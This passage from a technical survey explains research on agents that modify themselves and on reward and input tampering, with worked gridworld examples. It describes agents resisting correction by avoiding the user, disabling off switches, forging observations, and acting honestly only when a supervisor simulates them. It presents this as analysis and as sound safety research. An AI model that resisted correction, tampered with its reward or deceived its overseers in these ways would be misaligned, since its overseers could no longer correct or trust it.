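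- The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- The realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policies it will actually have.

In symbols, the value of an action at step $t$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \\
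\text{ignorant:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{present policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big] \\
\text{realistic:} &\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual policies}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h_k$ is the history of world actions and observations up to step $k$, and every utility lies between 0 and 1. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. The first two lines differ only in the subscript of $u$, and the last two only in the subscript of $\mathbb{E}$.

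| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the later one | either, with the same result | seeks it | may come to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | the present one | the later one | avoids harmful rewrites | resists correction |

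The word "ignorant" describes how the agent evaluates its options, not necessarily what it knows. An agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still evaluate its options as the ignorant agent does. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they assume that actions can never affect the agent itself. The 2021 analysis with causal influence diagrams revisits the ignorant and realistic designs under other names.

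Everitt and colleagues distinguish hedonistic self-modification from wireheading, a term they use only for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment. Under the looser usage of the older debate, both would count as wireheading.

### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves, and the interface returns the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's utility function is the latest reward. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets a certain command replace the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

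To see how each agent would evaluate this command, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, every move scores the same, so the agent has no reason to play well, and its play is worth only 0.1 per step by the original function. The command takes effect at the next step, so the agent makes one more good move before its play gets worse.

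| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ | $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ |
| Ignorant | $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ | $6$ |
| Realistic | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.5$ | $6$ |

The hedonistic agent issues the command because it counts the 1s that the new function will return. The ignorant agent scores the future with the original function, so those 1s don't attract it, but it assumes it will keep playing as well as before. It is therefore indifferent between rewriting itself and playing on, and might do either. The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the rewrite, so it does not issue the command.

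The hedonistic agent behaves as the informal argument predicts, and the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. The ignorant agent fits neither prediction, even though it judges the future by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the drive to preserve goals is effective only if an agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates how self-modification would change its behavior.

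### Why the results hold in general

Theorem 14, on the hedonistic agent, requires almost no assumptions about the environment. No utility can exceed 1, so no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that selects the function "always 1" at every step reaches this maximum whatever it does in the world, so it is optimal. This holds whether the agent predicts its later actions from its present policy or from its later policies, because every action scores 1. Everitt and colleagues associate this design with reinforcement learning, in which an agent optimizes the utility it receives at each step.

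After the rewrite, the agent's actions in the world can be arbitrarily bad by the original standard. Everitt and colleagues consider the worst case to be an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, which could be hard to stop. They also allow for a more benign outcome, in which the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down, and leave open which conditions lead to which. The outcome depends partly on how the agent scores a future in which someone undoes the rewrite. If the chess agent expected its designers to restore the old function after one step, and scored the later steps with that restored function, its future would be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$ instead of 10, so it would have a reason to keep them away. If it scored every step with the function "always 1", that future would still be worth 10, and it would have no reason to stop them.

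Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent, which assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they select at one step. The successor doesn't affect the agent's calculation because its utility function and its beliefs about the environment depend only on world actions and observations, and it expects its present policy to choose all its later actions. A rewrite that ruins the agent therefore has the same value as no rewrite, and an optimal ignorant agent may choose either.

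For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues admit that good performance is "nearly tautological". They measure performance by the original utility function, and the agent maximizes exactly that. The less obvious question is whether its successors, which it may have altered in many ways, also perform well. Theorem 16 states that they do. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every step $t$ and for every sequence of observations,

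$$Q_1\big(h,\ \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h,\ \pi_1(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $Q_1$ is the realistic value by the original utility function. The policy in charge at step $t$ makes a choice exactly as good as the original policy would have made.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value. Selecting the original policy, which has no such flaw, would be strictly better, so an optimal agent will not select the flawed successor. Any successor it selects must therefore act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice.

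The theorem still allows harmless rewrites. For example, if the chess agent replaced its utility function with one that halves every score, it would rank its options the same way and play the same moves. A realistic agent is indifferent to this change because its play is worth 6 either way under the original function. A hedonistic agent would reject it because its total would fall from 6 to 3. A realistic agent might also adopt code that runs faster and behaves in essentially the same way.

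Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The difference matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees a tie between every pair of successors, so it would never modify itself if it switched only for a strict gain. Without that rule, it could choose a disastrous successor. One version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine drops the rule and rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This is safe only if "worse" takes the machine's later behavior into account, as it does in his design.

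### The price of a stable goal

Like Omohundro's agent, a realistic agent has a motive to stop its designers from fixing a faulty utility function. If the chess agent's designers had mistakenly rewarded it for capturing pieces and then tried to reward winning instead, the agent would judge the change by how many captures it would lose. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues do not cover this resistance, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

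A similar difficulty arises if designers build the agent to learn its goals by changing its utility function. A realistic agent will judge each expected change by its current utility function, so it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

Self-modification can also reduce exploration. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility may explore too little and keep a wrong model of the world. Designers can counter this by making it sometimes act at random, or on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. Both methods typically lower the utility the agent expects. If occasional random moves reduced the chess agent's average from 0.6 to 0.57, it would expect to gain 0.3 in total by removing them. A realistic agent might therefore remove the mechanism that would have shown its estimate was wrong.

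### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the environment are modification-independent, meaning they depend on what happens in the world and not on how the agent has rewritten itself. For the utility function, this assumption makes the result stronger, because the theorem then shows that designers don't need to penalize self-modification to prevent it. If they did, they would have to write a utility function that penalizes harmful rewrites but not useful ones.

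For beliefs, the assumption is more restrictive, because it requires that the environment not react to the agent's internal changes. This fails when others can see what the agent values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an agent might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises, and issuing or resisting threats. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy something the agent values, but would leave the agent alone if it visibly stopped caring about that thing. If the agent expects to lose 3 units of utility to blackmail but only 1 by caring less, it does better under its current utility function by changing that function. The agent is fully realistic but still gives up part of its goal, which is possible because Theorem 16 does not apply to it.

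The theorem also covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor might act badly after an action the agent would never choose, and its designers would normally never find out. But if a hardware fault made the agent take that action, the theorem would guarantee nothing about what happened afterward.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. They deliberately exaggerate its powers by letting it make any modification at any time, which makes the theorem cover weaker agents too. But a real agent would have to learn what its actions do to its own program, and it might learn by damaging itself.

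The result does not extend to faked observations either. The realistic chess agent has no reason to change its utility function, but that function still equals the latest reward, so the agent could raise its total from 6 to 10 by altering the chess program to send a reward of 1 at every step.

### Agents that make small errors

All three theorems concern agents that optimize perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the 2016 model of self-modification to study slightly imperfect agents. They found that small errors in choosing actions can grow exponentially, while small errors in what the agent knows or values do not.

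To model errors in choosing actions, they suppose that the agent's choice at the start is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best available one. By step $t$, the policy in charge may be losing as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

in expected future utility compared with the original policy. The growth comes from discounting. A loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ as much when the agent evaluates it from step 1, so a very large loss can fit within a small tolerance if it comes late enough.

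With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an agent can earn at most 10. Let its tolerance $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, or 1 percent of that maximum. Suppose the agent considers a successor that plays perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing forever. Measured from step 1, the collapse reduces the total by only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, so the agent might accept the successor. From step 45 on, the successor loses everything it could have earned. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1 percent of the maximum, the successor would have to play perfectly for 459 steps. A more short-sighted agent can therefore deteriorate sooner.

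Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot rewrite itself, whose loss stays within $\varepsilon$. The comparison makes sense if that agent makes a new decision at every step with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. It gives step 45 full weight when it reaches that step, whereas the self-modifying agent decided what to do there at step 1, when it gave step 45 very little weight. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the loss is also zero, which recovers the result of Everitt and colleagues.

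An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong information selects successors that are optimal according to that information, so they repeat its mistake without adding to it. If its utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 out of 10 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Errors in its beliefs can cause larger losses. If the probabilities it gives to the next observation are off by at most 0.01, the bound on the loss is about 1.65. An agent that discounts the future too steeply also loses utility, but again self-modification does not make the loss grow over time.

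These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They also note that the collapse hardly matters to someone who discounts the future as steeply as the agent does. It matters to designers who care about the agent's later performance and added the discount factor only to make planning tractable. Knowing that it was prone to error might not help the agent, since its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

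An agent that must prove something about a rewrite's consequences before approving it, as the Gödel machine must, is limited instead by how far a formal system can reason about itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies such agents. If designers give the agent too much power to reason about itself, its reasoning becomes inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad rewrites, but if they give it too little, it cannot approve even obviously good ones.

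## Tampering with the reward function: judging the future by the current one

In the 2016 model of self-modification, only the agent could change its utility function. Designers often need to change reward functions too, usually because the first version was wrong. The 2021 causal-diagram analysis by Everitt and colleagues includes both kinds of change in one model. The model can show whether an agent has a motive to rewrite its reward function and whether it has a motive to stop its user from correcting that function.

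### A reward function that can change

The model is a Markov decision process with extra variables. $\Theta_t$ describes the implemented reward function at step $t$, and $\Theta_*$ describes the intended one, which never changes. A fixed formula $R$ takes a state and one of these descriptions and returns a number. In state $S_t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$.

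The distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$ determines how the implemented function changes from one step to the next. It covers both the user's corrections, which depend on $\Theta_*$, and the effects of the agent's action $A_t$.

An agent can influence its reward function without tampering, since a user who trains the function by giving feedback expects the agent's behavior to prompt some of that feedback. The modeler therefore has to list the conditions under which the user hopes the implemented function will come to match the intended one. Typically, these require the agent to leave the source code and the feedback alone. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. By this definition, an agent that dodges a correction may be tampering just as much as one that edits the code.

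The agent's first action, $A_1$, can affect both the next state and the next reward function, and the next reward depends on both. The diagram therefore contains two short paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent can earn reward along the left-hand path by changing the world, as its designers want, or along the right-hand path by changing the function that scores the world. A change to the function can persist, so it can also affect later reward through the longer path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$. A standard agent maximizes the sum of its observed rewards, so it may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. This is Claim 1 of the analysis, and it is worded with "may" because a diagram cannot prove that the agent has this goal.

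The model covers agents that act in the same environment where their reward function operates. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form to systems that gather data first and learn from it later, but they leave the details to others.

### Scoring the future with the present function

Current-reward evaluation removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$. At step $k$, a standard agent and a current-reward agent maximize the expected values of these sums:

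$$\text{standard:}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward:}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Here $m$ is the last step, and only the subscript of $\Theta$ differs. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function in force at that time. The current-reward agent scores every future state with $\Theta_k$, the function in force when it chooses its action. That action cannot change $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$ is already fixed.

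The two agents also need different information. A standard agent only has to predict the rewards it will receive. A current-reward agent has to predict states and then apply its reward function to them, so it needs a version of the function that it can run on predicted states. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem when he designed the Gödel machine.

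Changing the subscript does not fully determine how the agent behaves, because at the next step it will score the future with $\Theta_{k+1}$, which may be different. The agent might push rocks into a goal area for several steps and then, after the function changes, clear them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistent behavior, and an agent that plans ahead has to make some assumption about it. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs.

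A TI-considering agent predicts that a changed reward function will change its later actions. It plans backward, starting with its last decision. It works out which action it would choose in each possible state under each possible reward function, then does the same for each earlier decision, back to the present.

To draw this agent, Everitt and colleagues treat it as a series of separate players, one for each step, each with its own reward nodes. The first player's rewards all use $\Theta_1$, so the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to those rewards is gone. But $\Theta_2$ still determines what the second player will try to achieve, which leaves the path

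$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The first player may therefore have a reason to influence $\Theta_2$ to steer $A_2$. The second player serves $\Theta_1$ best if it has the same objective, so the first player does best to leave the reward function as it is. Claim 2 states that, under three assumptions discussed below, preserving the reward function is the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for it. Preserving the function allows changes as long as every policy that is optimal for the new function is also optimal for the old one. For example, the new function could break ties between options that the old one rated equally.

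A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions and it would never observe a later one. In its diagram, $A_2$ is the action it would choose if it still had $\Theta_1$. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ therefore disappears as well, and no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward that the agent counts. Claim 3 states that, under two of the three assumptions, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, so it has no motive to inflate or protect it.

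The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to program. It only has to predict which states each policy would lead to and add up their scores under $\Theta_k$, without predicting future reward functions or reasoning backward through its later decisions. But its predictions are wrong whenever the reward function changes, because the agent then abandons the policy it had assumed it would follow. Everitt and colleagues warn that optimizing for such a hypothetical future may limit how designers can train the agent.

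### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three agents with a small grid that contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves a piece by walking into it. At every step, it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each $\Theta$ is either 1 or $-1$. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are 1 for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The implemented function starts out with these values the wrong way round.

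Three tiles on the grid can change the reward function. Two are switches, one for each value, and stepping on a switch reverses the sign of its value. The third is the user's tile, and crossing it sets both values correctly. The function becomes the intended one if the agent crosses the user's tile and avoids the switches.

If the agent can move every piece into the goal area, the three designs end up with these scores per step:

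| Agent | Pieces in the goal area | Observed reward | Score by the initial function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the diamond and both rocks | 3 | 1 | $-1$ |
| TI-considering | both rocks | 2 | 2 | $-2$ |
| TI-ignoring | the diamond | 1 | $-1$ | 1 |

The value for rocks is already 1, so the standard agent steps once on the diamond switch to set the value for diamonds to 1 as well, then collects everything.

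The TI-considering agent leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user. It predicts that after a correction it would collect the diamond, which its current reward function scores at $-1$ per step, instead of the rocks, which score 2. If walking around the user takes two extra moves, the agent loses at most 4 points in total by doing so, while a correction would lose it 3 points at every step once the pieces are in place.

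The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to collect rocks. A wall blocks one side of its starting square and the user's tile lies just below it, so the direct route to the rocks crosses that tile. The agent expects to keep collecting rocks afterward, so it has no reason to go around. Once it has crossed, its reward function rewards diamonds, and it collects the diamond instead.

The TI-considering agent does worst of the three under the intended reward function, even though it never changes its own reward function. It also breaks the condition against walking around the user, so its behavior counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition.

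The TI-ignoring agent's success depends on where the user is. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no more reason to visit it than to avoid it. It would probably collect both rocks and score $-2$ per step under the intended reward function, like the TI-considering agent.

The public code for the example, in DeepMind's *AI safety gridworlds*, differs from the published description in that it has no user tile and its reward function is correct at the start. The larger of its two maps has one diamond and three rocks. If every piece can reach the goal area, stepping on the rock switch raises the best observed reward from 1 to 4 per step and lowers the intended score from 1 to $-2$. The code can therefore illustrate why a standard agent would tamper, but not the main difference between the two current-reward designs. With no user to avoid, an agent of either design has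 no reason to seek out the switches.

### The link to interrupting an agent

The idea of ignoring future changes came from research on how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets 0. Trying to carry in a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors. Its designers didn't intend this incentive, which arises because the robot treats their interventions as part of the task.

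Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act optimally on the assumption that it will never be interrupted again. They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. When someone presses an interrupt button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, and then returns to its base policy.

The comparison is between a base policy that is optimal if interruptions never happen and one that is optimal given that they do. In the example, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can stay in one place and get a reward of 0.9 per step or go to another and get 1 per step. Interruptions happen only in the second place, where they force the agent to take an action that gives no reward.

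Without interruptions, going to the second place is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If an interruption succeeds at least half the time, going is worth less than 1.75, so the policy that takes interruptions into account stays where nobody will interrupt it. It gets more reward than the policy that ignores interruptions, but Orseau and Armstrong prove that only the latter is safely interruptible.

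The first of these policies resembles a TI-considering agent and the second a TI-ignoring one. However, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function and want to keep their interventions from distorting what the agent learns, whereas the user in the rocks-and-diamonds example intervenes because the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues also note that the 2016 definition does not specify how safe interruptibility affects an agent's incentives. Their diagram of the TI-ignoring agent does specify this for changes to the reward function, because it contains no path through which such a change could bring the agent more reward.

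Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible. They present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lose reward. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the work a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction. The guarantee covers only interruptions that the designers have built into the agent, such as those triggered by a particular button or a digitally signed message.

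### What the missing arrows assume

Some arrows are missing from the two diagrams because of three assumptions. Claim 2 depends on all three, while Claim 3 depends only on the first and third.

Assumption 1 is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if others can inspect the function and react to it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent might then change its function to convince others that it will cooperate.

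For example, suppose a guard in the gridworld lets an agent use the goal area only if its reward function penalizes rocks. This gives a TI-ignoring agent that wants rocks a reason to get its reward function changed, because it expects to push the rocks past the guard afterward. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ runs through the guard's reaction, so it remains even though the agent ignores how the new function will affect its own later actions. A TI-considering agent would foresee that it would no longer want the rocks once it was past the guard.

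Assumption 2 is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Suppose a delivery robot's reward function penalizes crossing a certain bridge. If the robot deletes the penalty, the user restores it immediately if the bridge is icy and otherwise leaves it deleted. A TI-considering robot could delete the penalty just to find out whether the bridge is icy. A TI-ignoring robot has no such motive because it plans as if it would never see its later reward functions, so Claim 3 doesn't need Assumption 2.

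Assumption 3 is that the reward function is state-based, meaning that its score for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is in force by then. A function that rewards the agent for receiving a high reward would break this assumption. If $\Theta_1$ gives 1 point whenever the agent's reward counter is at its maximum, then changing $\Theta_2$ can raise the score that $\Theta_1$ assigns to the future. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$ returns, and the agent has the same motive to tamper as a standard agent. A bonus for keeping the reward function unchanged would also break the assumption, and would give even a TI-ignoring agent a motive to resist correction.

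The 2016 paper combined these conditions into a single requirement, modification-independence. Separating them shows which design depends on which condition. Everitt and colleagues say the assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling and may not fully hold in many contexts. They recommend judging case by case how far each one fails and what the consequences are.

### Why the ignorant agent returned as a safe design

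The three agents from 2021 closely match the three from 2016. The standard agent, like the hedonistic agent, scores each future step with the reward function it will have by then. The TI-considering agent corresponds to the realistic agent, and the TI-ignoring agent to the ignorant one. Everitt's 2018 thesis called these last two "corruption aware" and "corruption unaware".

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues listed self-damage as the ignorant agent's main risk. They concluded that any agent that might find a way to modify itself must be able to predict the consequences. Five years later, however, the design that behaved as intended in the gridworld was the one that leaves those consequences out of its plans.

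The two papers are consistent because they measure success differently. The 2016 paper measured it by the agent's initial utility function, tacitly assuming that this function captured what the designers wanted. In the gridworld, the initial function gives the TI-considering agent a score of 2, the standard agent 1 and the TI-ignoring agent $-1$. The intended function ranks them in the opposite order. Whether protecting the initial function helps or harms therefore depends on whether that function is right.

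The models also differ in whether an agent gives anything up by changing its function. In the 2016 model it gave up nothing, so an ignorant agent might pick a ruinous rewrite for no reason. In the gridworld, an agent has to walk to a switch to change its function. A TI-ignoring agent places no value on the change, so the time lost on the trip is enough to keep it away from a switch that is out of its way.

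Claim 3 rules out a motive to tamper, but the TI-ignoring agent could still tamper by accident. Suppose the reward function is correct from the start and the rock switch lies on the shortest route to the diamond. The agent walks over the switch because a detour would take longer. Its reward function then rewards rocks as well as diamonds, so it collects all three pieces and scores $-1$ per step by the intended function. A TI-considering agent would foresee this, walk around the switch and score 1.

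The better choice therefore depends on which problem is more likely. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the initial function is wrong, in which case the agent's route crosses the user's tile. If the function is right, there is a probability $a$ that the route crosses the rock switch. The expected scores per step by the intended function are then

$$\text{TI-considering:}\quad 1 - 3q \qquad\qquad \text{TI-ignoring:}\quad 1 - 2a(1-q).$$

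If $q$ is 10 percent, the TI-ignoring agent does better if $a$ is less than about 17 percent. The case for this agent would be stronger if the user could repair the function after an accident, and weaker if the user were hard to reach or accidents did lasting damage.

A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to protect its reward function, even from other people. It has no reason to stop a vandal who wants to flip the switches, or to keep open the channel through which its user sends corrections. A delivery robot of this kind might drive over the cable that carries its updates if that was the quickest way to a customer. Everitt and colleagues accept the tradeoff and say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

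In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found a similar tradeoff in trained agents. They sometimes overrode the agents' actions instead of changing their reward functions. Either change makes an agent's later behavior differ from its plan. They trained four learning algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one task, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random, making the goal harder to reach.

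Two of the algorithms, Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa, left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. The other two, a different variant of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, so none of the four behaved well in both tasks. The tasks were tiny, and Langlois and Everitt had simplified the whisky task to make learning easier, but the reason for the result does not depend on the size of the grid. Each algorithm took overridden actions into account either in both tasks or in neither, regardless of whether a supervisor or the whisky caused the override.

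An agent that ignores interventions can also lose a lot of reward. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent got 2 points for completing a task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in its reward function. But a supervisor simulated the agent's policy first. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent lost 3 points. The algorithms that ignored interventions kept trying to exploit the flaw and kept getting caught. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, since they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

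Designers can avoid the tradeoff in some cases by deciding in advance which changes the agent should ignore. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky, while still ignoring the supervisor, if its designers treated drunkenness as a change in the world instead of a change to the agent's actions. This requires the change to depend only on what the policy would do in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation test.

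The equivalent for reward functions would be an agent that ignores the prospect of its user's corrections but treats any other change to the function as damage to avoid. Its designers would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, such as a digital signature on every genuine update. The agent would then have a reason to walk around the switch but not the user. It would still have no reason to guard against a change with a stolen signature.

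## Tampering with the reward function's inputs: rewards computed from history or beliefs

Current-reward evaluation can remove an agent's motive to inflate its reward function, but not its motive to give that function false inputs. Suppose a self-driving car's reward function returns 1 whenever its GPS receiver places the car at its destination. A plan to forge the reading scores at least as high under this function as a plan to drive there, and it produces the reward sooner.

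Everitt and colleagues represent the problem with a decision process in which neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state $S_t$. Both receive the same observation,

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter to the task. The designers expect some variation in this relationship. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, for example, and they meant it to be able to do that. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the intended range, perhaps by holding a photograph in front of the lens. The definition refers to task-relevant features because the photograph changes nothing about the camera as a physical device, which still records whatever is in front of it.

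The agent's action can affect the observation function, which affects the next observation and through it the reward:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

Claim 6 states that a standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. Current-reward evaluation does not change this, because it removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward, and that arrow is not on this path.

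A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid illustrates the claim. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, and the fakes stay in view as the agent moves. The grid contains one diamond, so without fakes the agent earns at most 1 per step. An agent that fills its view with four fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area earns 4. The current reward function counts fake diamonds like real ones, so a current-reward agent has the same motive to use them as a standard agent has.

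The same remedy is harder to apply to the camera, where it would mean judging future states by how the camera works now. The reward function is a program that the agent can run on any input. The relationship between the world and the picture is much harder to query because its input is a state of the world, which the agent can only infer from what it has seen and done.

An agent has less reason to tamper with the reward function's inputs if it needs those inputs itself. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the whole view with fake diamonds also stops the agent from seeing where it is going. The motive is stronger if the reward function has its own camera, since the agent can then falsify that camera's image without losing its own view.

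### Hibbard's proposal: score the inferred world

Hibbard's solution was to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He arrived at it partly by introspection. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief. A movie would not change his beliefs about the real world, because he would know that the events it showed were not happening.

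The proposal has two steps. First, the agent looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. Second, it applies a utility function to the program's hidden states. It cannot be certain what these are, so it averages over the possibilities:

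$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\; u_{q^*}(h, z),$$

where $z$ is one possible history of the hidden states. The history $h$ has to include the agent's actions. Without them, the agent could not take into account that it had blocked its own view.

The designers cannot refer directly to variables in a model that the agent has not learned yet, so they write the utility function as a description. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent learns its model during a training period. It then looks for something in the model that fits the description and starts to maximize the resulting utility.

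### What the agent loses by opening the box

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is 0 or 1. They change as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_t &= r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \quad\text{with probability } 0.99, \text{ and the opposite value otherwise,}\\
r_t &= s_{t-1},\\
v_t &= r_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It has a simple delusion box, and when it opens the box, it sees two values of its own choosing in place of $s$ and $v$. At each step it names a value and scores 1 if that value equals $r$.

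During training, the agent has to infer that a third variable exists. With the box closed, the two visible values usually repeat a seven-step sequence, but two variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps. If the agent opens the box for a few steps and closes it again, it usually finds that the sequence has advanced as if the box had stayed closed, so something else in the world must store the position in the sequence. Hibbard searched 1,458 candidates by computer and found that only the rules above, without the random flips, produce this sequence in so short a form. He concedes that coincidences in the data could lead the agent to a different model, but considers this very unlikely after long enough training.

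Once the agent knows the rules, it can score a point at every step with the box closed, because $r_t$ equals $s_{t-1}$, which it has just seen. If it opens the box for one step, it has to predict the value of $s$ that it missed. It is right 99 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01. If it keeps the box open for 50 steps, the chance that no random flip has broken the sequence is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. Its guess would still be right about 78 percent of the time, since flips can cancel out and some do not affect the value it has to guess at that step. The longer the box stays open, the closer the agent's accuracy falls to 50 percent.

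The agent gets nothing in return for this loss, because its score does not depend on the values it sees. An agent that scored a point whenever the first visible value was 1 would behave differently, because it could score at every step with the box but only about half the time in the long run without it.

In the first example, the agent scores itself on a variable it never sees. The second example tests whether its protection depends on this by having the agent predict a variable $s$ that it normally sees directly. This variable takes a new random value every four steps, so the agent can predict it with certainty on three steps out of four and must guess on the other. Its average score is $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. Keeping the box open would reduce this to 0.5.

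The utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent has to distinguish that variable from the observation itself. It can do so by briefly falsifying the observation and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something outside the agent must have stored it.

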